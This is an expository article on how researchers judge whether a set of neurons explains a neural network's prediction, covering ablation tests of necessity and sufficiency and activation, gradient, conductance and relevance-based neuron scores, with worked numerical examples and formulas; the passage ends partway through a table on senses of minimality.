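# Judging whether a set of neurons explains a neural network's prediction: removal tests and activation-based saliency

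## What is claimed when a set of neurons is said to explain a prediction

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or the opening words of a sentence, into a prediction through many layers of arithmetic. Training sets the weights in that arithmetic, so engineers can't point to a line of code that made the network label a given photograph a ski resort. Interpretability researchers try to find the parts of a trained network that account for what it did. Often they identify a small set of neurons, perhaps six or twenty out of many thousands, and say that the set explains the prediction. This claim can mean several things, and good evidence for one meaning may not be evidence for another.

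### Neurons and activations

A neuron is one hidden unit of a network. For a given input, it outputs a single number, called its activation, and researchers say the neuron fires when this number is far from zero.

In a convolutional network, the classic design for image recognition, a neuron is a filter, a small block of weights that the network slides across the image or the output of the previous layer. The filter outputs a high number, or activation, wherever the input matches the pattern in its weights. This gives one activation per position, which researchers usually reduce to a single number, such as the peak. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One of the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer responded to airplanes, though nobody had labelled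 airplanes in the training photographs. A threshold on the filter's peak activation distinguished airplanes from other objects in a different image collection with 85.6 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer holds a vector, called the residual stream, for each token of the text (a word or a piece of one) and updates it layer by layer. Attention blocks carry information between tokens, while MLP blocks, or feed-forward networks, process each token separately. An MLP block first maps the vector to a wide intermediate layer, whose units are called neurons. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which many of the experiments use, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. Each neuron has input weights, which determine how strongly it fires (its activation), and an output vector, which stays fixed after training. The block multiplies the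 output vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream, so the activation determines how much of that fixed vector is added.

The number of neurons needed depends heavily on where the activations are measured. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared these intermediate activations with the output of the whole block, after the neurons' contributions have merged. Sets of intermediate neurons could be about a hundred times smaller than sets taken from the block's output and serve the same purpose. Some papers use "neuron" more broadly. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) applies it to any single dimension of any component's output.

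Recent language models complicate the picture with gates. The commonest design is SwiGLU, which Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral all use, according to *Prox* (2026). As Gerstner and Schütze (2025) explain in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, a SwiGLU neuron has two sets of input weights instead of one. With $x$ for the normalised residual stream, its activation $a$ and its contribution are

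$$a = \mathrm{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x), \qquad \text{contribution} = a\, w_{\text{out}}$$

Swish is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to almost zero. Suppose the gate term $w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ is 3 and the input term $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is 2. Swish turns 3 into about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7. If the input term were −2, the activation would be about −5.7, and the block would subtract the output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. The same neuron can push the prediction towards a word in one sentence and away from it in another.

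In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) found that 47 and 48 percent of the components that carried predictions in two small gated models fired negative, compared with none in the older, ungated GPT-2. Oskin then amplified such components and used their output vectors to forecast which words would gain. Forecasts that ignored the sign of the activation were right for only 4 to 11 percent of the negative-firing components. Yet neuron analyses have tended to focus on large positive activations. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) traces this to an earlier generation of networks whose neurons could not go below zero.

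### The number that stands for the prediction

Testing whether neurons matter for a prediction requires a number that represents the prediction, here called the metric M. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. M is often the logit of the chosen answer minus the logit of an alternative. Arora and colleagues use sentence openings such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" and not "is". If the logit of "are" is 14 and that of "is" is 9, then M is 5, which makes "are" about 150 times as probable as "is".

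The logit of "are" alone is not a reliable measure, because removing parts of a transformer moves all the logits together. The removal shrinks the vector that reaches the model's last step, a normalisation that divides by the vector's size. A raw logit mixes this common shift with the change specific to the word, while a difference between two logits cancels the shift. In GPT-2, Oskin found that the raw logit and the difference gave different results in up to 45 percent of cases on whether a removal had helped or hurt the prediction.

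The choice of M also determines what is being explained. A neuron that raises "are" and "is" by the same amount doesn't change the difference between them, even if it is important for predicting a verb at all. Likewise, a set of neurons that explains why the model prefers "are" to "is" does not necessarily explain why it prefers "are" to "went". Other experiments measure the network's accuracy on a class of images, or how much the whole list of next-word probabilities changes, so they test somewhat different claims.

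### Firing, necessity and sufficiency

"These neurons explain the prediction" may mean only that they fire on this input. It may mean that the prediction depends on them, so that the network would have answered differently without them. Or it may mean that they are enough to produce the prediction when the other neurons are disabled.

A researcher can find which neurons fire by running the network and reading their activations. Testing whether the prediction depends on a set of neurons, or whether the set is sufficient for it, requires an experiment, usually ablation. The researcher replaces a neuron's activation with a value that no longer carries its information, such as zero or the neuron's average over many inputs, and reruns the network. A set is necessary if the prediction fails when the set is ablated, and sufficient if the prediction still holds when everything else is ablated.

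Bau and colleagues had evidence of all three kinds for one class of scene. The four filters, out of 512, that mattered most for recognising ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. The network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 percent accuracy, which fell to 64.0 percent when these four filters were set to zero. Zeroing the top twenty cut it to 53.5 percent, close to chance, while accuracy over all 365 classes hardly changed. When the researchers instead zeroed the other 492 filters, accuracy on ski resorts was still 77.7 percent.

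These three properties don't always occur together. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, that a neuron can fire strongly to no effect because a later layer cancels what it wrote. A set of neurons can also be sufficient to change a prediction without being necessary for it. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examines a simple classifier that reads 9,216 activations of BERT, an older language model, and labels texts as human or machine-written. Copying in the activations of a small selected set from another text flipped "human" verdicts 10 to 16 times as often as copying in random ones, so the set was enough to change the verdict. But for five of the six text generators, ablating the set made no detectable difference to accuracy, because many other neurons carried the same information.

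Neurons within a set can also be redundant with one another. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, one in each of six layers, that promote words beginning with a vowel after the article "an". The paper measures damage by the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after ablation, which is zero when nothing changes. Ablating all six gave a median of 4.99, while ablating six random neurons mostly gave values near zero. Keeping the six, plus four neurons that are active on a large share of all text, and ablating the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers gave 0.053. The group therefore passes both tests. But when the researchers also ablated any one of the six from this reduced set, the average damage stayed between 0.06 and 0.07, about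 the same as with all six in place. A group can thus be necessary even when no single member is, and someone who tested these neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

The question of how many neurons explain a prediction therefore has no single answer. Oskin studied a small GPT-2-style model with 46,080 components, counting MLP neurons and comparable units of attention. At the median, 53 components carried 90 percent of the prediction, removing 13 was enough to change it, and 8 could produce it alone. These 8 were not simply the largest contributors, since the top 8 by contribution reproduced the prediction only 7 percent of the time.

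"Alone" also needs qualifying, because each experiment left some of the network's computation intact. Bau and colleagues ablated filters in one layer and left the rest of the network running. Shilov and colleagues ablated MLP neurons in six layers, at the last token only, and left attention and the other 26 layers intact. Oskin emptied every layer, but only at the position of the prediction. In each case the set is sufficient given what was left intact, and the claim is stronger when less is left intact.

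### Choosing a set and testing it

A selector is any rule that ranks neurons and returns a set of them. Selectors fall into three broad families. Activation heuristics pick the neurons that fire most strongly, most often or most selectively on the inputs of interest. Gradient and relevance attribution methods estimate how much each neuron contributed to M without removing any neurons. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version in which a neuron scores high if its activation differs between two contrasting inputs and the prediction is sensitive to that difference. Removal methods ablate neurons and rank them by the resulting damage.

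Selecting a set of neurons is a separate step from testing it. Arora and colleagues selected neurons by attribution on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the set by ablation on 40 pairs they had not used for selection. An attribution score predicts the effect of an intervention, and the ablation tests that prediction. Removal can be used for either step, so it is easy to confuse the two. Bau and colleagues used it for both. They ranked filters by removing them one at a time on the training images, then removed whole groups on held-out images. If they had tested the groups on the training images, the groups would have seemed important partly because the researchers had chosen them for the damage their removal caused on those same images.

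### Faithful explanations and plausible ones

Snow, mountains, houses and trees are just what a person would mention when asked how to recognise a ski resort. This makes the four filters a plausible explanation, but it tells us little about whether the network used them. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the distinction that the field still works with. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects what the model actually did. (Many papers also use "faithfulness" as the name of one particular sufficiency score, which is a narrower thing.)

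Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations are useful doesn't establish that they are faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model and would make better decisions, even though every explanation was unfaithful.

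An explanation needs a test that it could fail, a condition that *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) also sets. Ablation is such a test. If accuracy on ski resorts had stayed at 81 percent without the four filters, their labels would have been just as appealing, but there would have been strong reason to doubt the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg add that faithfulness comes in degrees. An explanation simplifies, so it will be wrong on some inputs, and the useful question is how far and where one can rely on it.

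### One prediction or a whole task

The ski-resort result is about a class of photographs, so the same twenty filters may not explain why the network recognised one particular photograph, such as one of a chairlift in summer. Sajjad and colleagues call explanations of a single example local and explanations over many examples global. They warn that a neuron's role in one example may not reflect its role over a large body of text.

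Averages can hide large effects on some inputs and the lack of an effect on others. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported that removing one unit from an image network barely changes overall accuracy but significantly reduces accuracy on some classes. The six "an" neurons are necessary on most prompts that end in "an", but not on a stock phrase such as "to give you an", where the next word is almost certainly "example". Sets that researchers find for single predictions may also have little in common. In the models that Oskin examined, at least 79 percent of the distinct components in the sufficient sets appeared in the set for only one prediction.

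### What people do with such sets

Engineers and auditors act on these sets, and different uses depend on different claims. Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, note that attribution scores increasingly guide pruning, interpretability work and editing for safety, though researchers rarely test directly whether the scores identify causally important parts.

Pruning deletes parts of a network to make it smaller or faster. The remaining neurons must be sufficient for everything the model will have to do. If the selector removes a neuron that has low activation but is necessary, the model loses an ability, perhaps one that nobody thought to test.

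Editing changes a few neurons to alter one behaviour, which works only if that behaviour depends on them and other behaviours do not. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) reports an edit that stopped a small Gemma 4 model from getting stuck repeating itself. Changing the output vectors of two neurons removed every loop in a set of 128 test runs and lowered no benchmark score by more than 0.74 percentage points. However, knowing where a computation happens does not always show where to edit. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compared the layers where facts seemed to be recalled with the layers where edits worked best, and found a correlation of 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in another.

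Auditing probably requires the strongest claim. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it, and takes the explanation for the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is a set of neurons that merely fire, they may have nothing to do with the prediction. If the prediction depends on the set but the set is not sufficient for it, finding nothing objectionable in the set does not rule out a problem with the model, because the defendant's race or postcode could still affect the prediction through other neurons.

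## Scoring neurons by their activations and gradients

A selector must score every neuron before it picks a set. The natural score is the damage that ablating the neuron does to the prediction, but measuring it takes a separate run of the network for each neuron, or 458,752 runs for a single prompt in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers have therefore developed scores that take less computation. Those that take the least use only the activations from one run. More elaborate scores also use the sensitivity of M to each neuron, which brings them closer to the effect of ablation.

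### How strongly a neuron fires

The simplest score is the activation itself, usually averaged over a set of inputs $D$:

$$\text{score}_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} a_j(x)$$

Running the network once on each input (a forward pass) gives the activations of all its neurons. The highest-scoring neurons are those that fire most strongly on these inputs.

Sajjad and colleagues describe several versions that start from a concept, such as a part of speech. One ranks neurons by their mean activation on examples of the concept. Another treats the activation as a detector and measures how precisely it picks out those examples. A third measures the overlap between the sentences on which a neuron's activation exceeds a threshold and the sentences that contain the concept. The survey classifies all three as unconnected to the model's prediction, and M appears in none of their formulas.

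Raw activations are also hard to compare between neurons, because some neurons have larger activations than others on almost any input. To correct for this, Shilov and colleagues tried standardising each activation and, separately, multiplying it by the length of the neuron's output vector. The product measures how much the neuron adds to the residual stream, but that addition may be irrelevant to M.

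An activation also can't show whether a neuron supports the answer or opposes it. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) made this point in *How Important Is a Neuron?* about ReLU neurons, the standard kind at the time. A ReLU passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its activation is never negative. Suppose such a neuron has an activation of 3, and each unit of activation lowers M by 2. The neuron lowers M by 6, yet it gets the same score as a neuron with the same activation that raises M by 6. Gated neurons can have negative activations, but the sign of the activation still doesn't show whether the neuron supports the answer, because the effect also depends on whether its output vector raises or lowers M.

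### How selectively a neuron fires

A neuron that fires strongly on everything will come near the top of a ranking by mean activation, whatever the inputs. Selectivity scores avoid this by comparing a neuron's behaviour across classes of input. The best-known example concerns languages. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, proposed language activation probability entropy, or LAPE. They ran a model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language and recorded $p_{jk}$, the share of tokens in language $k$ on which neuron $j$ fired. They then rescaled each neuron's shares to add up to 1 and computed the entropy, a measure of how evenly the firing is spread:

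$$p'_{jk} = \frac{p_{jk}}{\sum_m p_{jm}}, \qquad \text{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k p'_{jk} \log p'_{jk}$$

A neuron that fires on 60 percent of French tokens and 3 percent of tokens in each of two other languages has rescaled shares of 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045, and an entropy of about 0.37. A neuron that fires equally often in all three has an entropy of 1.10, the maximum for three languages. Low entropy therefore indicates a language-specific neuron.

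Rescaling discards the overall rate of firing. A neuron that fires a hundred times less often, on 0.6 percent of French tokens and 0.03 percent of the others, also scores 0.37. Tang and colleagues therefore took the neurons in the lowest 1 percent of LAPE scores and kept only those that exceeded a minimum firing rate in at least one language. The minimum was the 95th percentile of all firing rates. In the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, this was 0.515, so a selected neuron had to fire on more than half the tokens of at least one language.

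In that model they found about 23,000 such neurons. Six other languages each had roughly 5,000 to 6,200, but English had only 836. They suggest that English needs fewer dedicated neurons because it dominates the training data. The formula could also contribute to the gap, because a neuron that is essential for English but fires just as often in every other language has the highest possible entropy, so LAPE can never select it.

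The definition of firing is crude too. Tang and colleagues counted a gated neuron as active whenever its gate output was above zero, ignoring the input term that multiplies it. A neuron with a gate output of 3 and an input term of −2 counts as firing, although its activation is negative. A neuron with a gate output barely above zero counts as much as one with a large gate output. They also tested a variant that used mean activation values instead of firing rates, but it separated the languages less cleanly.

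LAPE is still widely used. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied it to 21 languages in four newer models. In Llama-3.1-8B, they selected the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores and found 1,492 neurons for Tibetan and 681 for Chinese. Swedish and Danish shared 290 neurons, about three quarters of each language's set, so a "language-specific" neuron can belong to more than one language. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the method depends heavily on its thresholds. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later revision that also considers a neuron's highest firing rate in any language.

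The same idea works for any set of classes. *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) compares several methods for selecting neurons linked to emotions in speech. One ranks neurons by how often they fire for an emotion, and another uses the entropy across emotions. A third uses the distance between a neuron's firing rate for one emotion and its average rate over all of them. This distance ignores sign, so a neuron that fires unusually rarely for anger can be selected for anger.

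All of these scores can be computed with only forward passes. Tang and colleagues used ablation to test separately whether the model needs the selected neurons.

### Activation times gradient

To bring the prediction into the score, researchers use the gradient $\partial M / \partial a_j$, the rate at which M changes when the activation of neuron $j$ changes slightly. A backward pass, the procedure that also trains networks, works back from the prediction and gives this rate for all the neurons at once. Multiplying it by the neuron's activation, or more generally by the distance from a baseline value $a'_j$, gives

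$$\text{score}_j = (a_j - a'_j)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j}$$

The product estimates how much M would fall if the activation dropped to its baseline while the slope stayed constant. With a baseline of zero, the ReLU neuron that lowered M by 6 now scores 3 × (−2) = −6, which has the right sign and size.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) call this score input times gradient in *Matryoshka attribution*. Many papers call it attribution patching when the baseline comes from a second input. Papers also treat the sign differently. In *RelP*, Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) subtract in the opposite order, so a neuron that supports the answer has a negative score. Shilov and colleagues take the absolute value, which puts neurons that support the answer and neurons that oppose it back into one list.

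The score's main attraction is that it takes little compute. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) uses it with a zero baseline because more accurate gradient methods would take too much compute to run on every neuron in models of 4 to 20 billion parameters. Shilov and colleagues computed it on ten million prompts, with the log-probability of the model's top prediction as M. To check the score, they compared its top neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B with those that other researchers had identified, by a more laborious method, as performing addition. The 40 highest-scoring neurons in that layer included 17 of the 28 known for plain addition and 14 of the 15 known for questions about weekdays. Under the same ablation tests, groups of neurons built from the product of activation and gradient also explained a larger share of prompts than groups built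 from either alone.

The weakness is the assumption of a constant slope. The gradient describes M near the current activation, but ablation may move the activation far from there. Dhamdhere and colleagues give two small examples of what can go wrong.

In the first, a neuron computes $y = 2x$ and the network's output is $z = \min(y, 1)$. The baseline input is $x = 0$, where the output is 0. At $x = 1$ the neuron's activation is 2 and the output is 1. The output is now saturated, meaning that small changes in $y$ make no difference to it. The gradient is therefore zero, and so is the score, although without this neuron the output would fall from 1 to 0. (The paper prints $\max(y, 1)$, but that function has a slope of 1 at $y = 2$. The argument needs one that is flat there.)

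The second fault is overshoot. Let the neuron compute $y = x$ and the output be $\max(y - 1, 0)$, which stays at zero until $y$ passes 1. At $x = 1.1$ the output is 0.1 and the slope is 1, so the score is 1.1 × 1 = 1.1. The neuron receives credit for eleven times the entire output, because the calculation extends the slope back over a stretch where the output was flat. (The paper places the input just below 1, where the gradient is zero and the score is correctly zero. The overshoot occurs just above 1.)

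### Integrated gradients and conductance

Both faults come from measuring the slope at a single point. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017 to score the pixels of an image, instead accumulates slopes along a path. The path starts at an uninformative baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. Dhamdhere and colleagues extended the method to hidden neurons under the name conductance. Their original formula summed over every input feature, which made it slow to compute, and they limited their ablation test to 100 images for that reason. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the chain rule removes this sum:

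$$\text{Cond}_j = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j}\,\frac{d a_j}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \;\approx\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j}\right|_{x^{(i)}} \left[a_j(x^{(i)}) - a_j(x^{(i-1)})\right]$$

Here $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input, and $x^{(i)}$ is the $i$-th of $n$ evenly spaced points on the path. At each point, the method multiplies the gradient by the change in the neuron's activation since the previous point.

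Conductance avoids both faults. In the saturated example, $y$ moves from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 while $y$ goes from 0 to 1 and zero after that, so the conductance is 1, which equals the change in the output. In the overshoot example, the slope is zero until $y$ reaches 1 and is 1 as $y$ goes from 1 to 1.1, so the conductance is 0.1.

A neuron thus gets credit only if its activation changes while the output is responding to it. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that changes only along a stretch of the path where the model's output is flat, so the method counts it as unimportant. A refinement, Integrated Decision Gradients, takes most of its samples where the output is changing.

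A neuron's score has to include the change in its activation. An earlier measure, internal influence, averaged the gradient along the path and left the activation out. Dhamdhere and colleagues consider a neuron that computes $y = -x$ and passes $y$ on as the output. At $x = 1$ the output is −1, but the gradient with respect to $y$ is +1 everywhere, so internal influence gives the neuron a score of +1, while conductance gives −1. They admit that such examples are caricatures, but they also found scores with the wrong sign in a real network that classified reviews as positive or negative. However, when they ablated single filters in an image network, activation times gradient matched the effect of the ablation more closely than conductance did.

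"Integrated gradients on neurons" can refer to several calculations. Arora and colleagues, in their work on sparse circuits, distinguish conductance from two others. One of these, IG-inputs, averages the gradient along the same path, then multiplies it by the neuron's total change in activation. This is a fair approximation of conductance if the activation changes at a steady rate. But suppose the activation rises from 0 to 4 in the first half of the path, where M's slope with respect to it is 0, and stays at 4 in the second half, where the slope is 1. Conductance is then 0, while IG-inputs gives 4 × 0.5 = 2.

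IG-activations, the version they used in their own experiments, leaves the input alone and moves the activation itself from its baseline to its actual value:

$$\text{score}_j = (a_j - a'_j)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_j}\right|_{a_j = a_j^{(i)}}, \qquad a_j^{(i)} = a'_j + \tfrac{i}{n}(a_j - a'_j)$$

The original method's guarantees may not hold for either variant, so a paper that reports integrated gradients on neurons should specify which formula it used.

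### Relevance propagation and RelP

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, replaces the path with a set of bookkeeping rules. It starts with M at the output and distributes it backwards. Each neuron passes its share, called its relevance $R$, to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. For a linear layer with weights $w_{ij}$, the basic rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

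If two inputs contribute 8 and −2 to a neuron's value of 6, and the neuron's relevance is 3, then the inputs receive relevances of 4 and −1.

Transformers also contain steps that are not linear, and these need rules of their own. Jafari and colleagues combined such rules with attribution patching to make relevance patching, or RelP. It keeps the formula for activation times gradient but takes the gradient from a simplified copy of the network:

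$$\text{score}_j = (a_j - a'_j)\,\frac{\partial M_{\text{simplified}}}{\partial a_j}$$

The copy makes the same prediction on the input, since the simplifications affect only the backward pass. Arora and colleagues developed the method concurrently and were the first to apply it to individual MLP neurons. They freeze three quantities, treating each as a constant with the value it had on this input.

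The first is in the Swish function, which multiplies its input by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. At an input of 3, Swish outputs 2.86. Its slope there is 1.09, so slope times input gives 3.26, which is too large. At −3, the output is −0.14, but slope times input gives +0.26, which has the wrong sign. If the factor is frozen (treated as a constant), the slope equals the factor, and slope times input equals the output exactly in both cases.

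Normalisation is a bigger problem. It divides a vector by its size, so doubling the vector leaves the result unchanged. The ordinary input-times-gradient scores of the vector's entries therefore add up to practically zero, however much the prediction depends on them. Jafari and colleagues call this relevance collapse. Treating the divisor as a constant prevents it, because the step then only rescales the vector.

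The third frozen quantity is the attention weights, which determine how much each token takes from the others. Freezing them makes attention linear too, but a neuron that matters only by changing later attention weights then gets no credit. A related method, AttnLRP, does pass relevance back through the attention weights. However, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), its rule for the softmax, the step that computes those weights, doesn't preserve total relevance.

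After the freezing, the only nonlinear step left is the multiplication inside a gated MLP block. Suppose the gate is 3 and the input term is 4, so their product is 12. The gradient with respect to each factor is the other factor, so the gate's score is 3 × 4 = 12 and the input term's score is 4 × 3 = 12. Together they receive 24, twice the product. The half rule divides the gradient by two at every such multiplication, so each factor receives 6. Without it, the credit would double each time it passed back through a gated block, and a route through three blocks would be counted eight times.

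RelP needs only one backward pass, while Arora and colleagues used ten for integrated gradients. RelP also matched the effects of real interventions much better than ordinary gradients did in tests by Jafari and colleagues. The two approaches can agree closely. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) applied both to Pythia-1B, a small language model, and 44 of the top 50 neurons were the same.

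The table gives the cost for one input when a method scores all the neurons.

| Score | What it estimates | Network passes |
|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | How strongly the neuron fires | 1 forward |
| LAPE and other selectivity scores | For which class the neuron fires | 1 forward |
| Activation times gradient | Effect on M of removing the neuron, assuming a constant slope | 1 forward and 1 backward; a second forward for a counterfactual baseline |
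| Conductance and integrated gradients | The neuron's share of the change in M along a path | About $n$ forward and $n$ backward; $n$ is often 5 to 30 |
| RelP | The neuron's share of M under the propagation rules | Same as activation times gradient |
| Ablation of each neuron in turn | Nothing; it measures the effect directly | 1 forward per neuron |

The number of passes is only a rough guide to running time. When Shrikumar and colleagues timed their implementations on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, conductance with ten steps took 564 seconds and activation difference times gradient took 14 seconds. *Matryoshka attribution* also describes expected gradients, which reduces the computation needed for integrated gradients by taking the gradient at one random point on the path for each example and relying on the average over many examples.

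### Conservation

The half rule and the frozen divisor both serve a property called conservation: the scores in any one layer add up to the change in M from the baseline,

$$\sum_{j \in \text{layer}} \text{score}_j = M(x) - M(x')$$

Conductance has this property. In a transformer, the residual stream carries part of the signal past each MLP block, so the scores of the block's neurons add up to the total only when the share that bypasses the block is included. Arora and colleagues prove conservation for RelP with a zero baseline, where the total is M itself. With a counterfactual baseline, the frozen constants still come from the original input, so the sum may not equal the actual change in M.

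Conservation puts the scores of different layers on a common scale. If M is 5, a score of 0.5 is a tenth of M, whether the neuron is in layer 3 or layer 30. A selector that takes the top 200 neurons from the whole network needs this common scale. Without conservation, early neurons might rank high only because several gated blocks each doubled their credit during the backward pass, or low because a normalisation step removed it.

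Heat maps may not reveal a loss of conservation. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) extended AttnLRP in the obvious way to five image transformers with more complicated designs. The total relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew several times over. The heat maps still highlighted the right objects, because even scores that add up to zero have a highest value. Anyone using such a method should check the sums directly.

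Adding scores from different layers can count the same effect twice, even when the scores share a common scale. If a neuron in layer 5 affects the prediction by activating one in layer 20, both receive credit. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* avoids this by not passing credit back through later MLP blocks, but this underrates neurons that work through those blocks. The paper concludes that neither choice is clearly unbiased.

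Conservation also doesn't guarantee that the right neurons get the credit. Dividing M equally among all the neurons in a layer would satisfy conservation without explaining the prediction. Large positive and negative scores can also cancel and still give the correct total. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that the sum of the scores equals the effect of ablation only if the whole layer is ablated. The two can differ for a subset of neurons, which is what a selector returns. More generally, a theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, which *Matryoshka attribution* discusses, shows that any method satisfying both conservation and linearity, another common requirement, can fail to beat random guessing at inferring how a model would respond to local changes in its input.

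### The choice of baseline

Every score that contains $a'_j$ measures a difference from a baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes choosing the baseline as deciding what counts as the absence of a feature. For a neuron, the baseline is usually either zero or the neuron's activation on a counterfactual input, which is the original input minimally changed so that the right answer is different.

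Suppose the prompt is "The parents", the counterfactual is "The parent", and M is the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". One neuron pushes towards "are" on both prompts, with an activation of 4 on each and a gradient of 0.5. Activation times gradient with a zero baseline gives it a score of 2, but the counterfactual baseline gives it 0 because its activation is the same on both prompts. A second neuron has an activation of 0 on "The parents" and 3 on "The parent", with a gradient of −0.5. Its score is 0 with the zero baseline and (0 − 3) × (−0.5) = 1.5 with the counterfactual baseline, because its inactivity on "The parents" favours "are".

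A zero baseline is therefore suited to asking what produced this value of M, while a counterfactual baseline is suited to asking what made the model treat these two inputs differently. The counterfactual question is usually more specific, but it needs a suitable pair of inputs. Arora and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to construct such pairs for many interesting behaviours, and they use the zero baseline in those cases.

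A baseline of zero also has drawbacks. If a neuron is rarely near zero, its score partly reflects its usual level of activity. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* adds that in path methods, a path from a zero input can pass through inputs unlike any in the training data, where training has not constrained the gradients. An average input avoids some of these problems but may itself be highly atypical.

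The baseline also affects which score looks best in a removal test. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) analyses a linear model and a test that removes the highest-scoring inputs first and measures how fast the prediction falls. If removal means setting an input to zero, input times gradient and integrated gradients are provably optimal. With a different replacement value, the plain gradient is optimal instead. A score can therefore do well in a removal test partly because it assumes the same baseline as the test.

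## Finding critical neurons by removing them

Removal methods ablate neurons and build a set from the results, rather than estimating the effects of ablation with gradient or relevance scores. The effect of removing one neuron depends on which others are still there, and nobody can test every combination. The layer of 512 filters that Bau and colleagues studied has $2^{512}$ subsets. About 2.8 billion of these contain exactly four filters, and each would need its own run on every image. Removal methods differ mainly in which few subsets they test.

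### One neuron at a time

The simplest procedure ablates neuron $j$, reruns the network, records how far M moved, restores the neuron and goes on to the next:

$$\Delta_j = \left|M(x) - M(x;\, a_j \leftarrow 0)\right|$$

The set consists of the neurons whose removal changes the output most. Testing them individually takes one forward pass per neuron for every input, so researchers often use the first-order approximation $|a_j\, \partial M/\partial a_j|$, the absolute value of activation times gradient with a zero baseline. This approximation needs only one forward and one backward pass per input, but it has the same faults as activation times gradient.

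Even exact ablation can mislead when neurons interact. Suppose either of two neurons is enough to keep M at 10, and M falls to 0 only when both are removed. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so both score 0. Now suppose M falls from 10 to 0 if either neuron is removed. Each neuron then scores 10, and the scores add up to 20, twice the drop from removing both.

### Greedy removal

Greedy removal partly addresses this problem by keeping removed neurons out while it tests the rest. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) define the procedure formally in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*. It starts with the whole network, an order for the neurons (for instance, from the last layer to the first) and a criterion for passing, such as a limit on how far the logits may move. It ablates each neuron in turn, leaving it out if the network still passes and restoring it otherwise, so a network of $N$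 neurons needs $N$ tests. The result depends on the order because, when two neurons are interchangeable, the procedure removes the one it tests first and keeps the other.

The surviving set may be "minimal" only in a weak sense. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four senses using a toy network with two input bits, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six components. The components $v_1$ to $v_6$ compute $x_2$, $x_1$, $x_1$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$, $x_1 \oplus x_2$ and 0. Here $\oplus$ is XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network outputs the XOR of all six components. The duplicates cancel, so the output is always $x_2$.

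| Sense of "minimal" | Requirement | Example | Tests for $N$ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular neuron breaks the set | $v_1$ to $v_5$ | About $\log N$ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single neuron breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Up to about $N^2$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of neurons breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ | $N$, if adding neurons never breaks a passing set |
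| Cardinally minimal | No passing set is smaller | $v_1$ | Up to $2^N$ by plain search |

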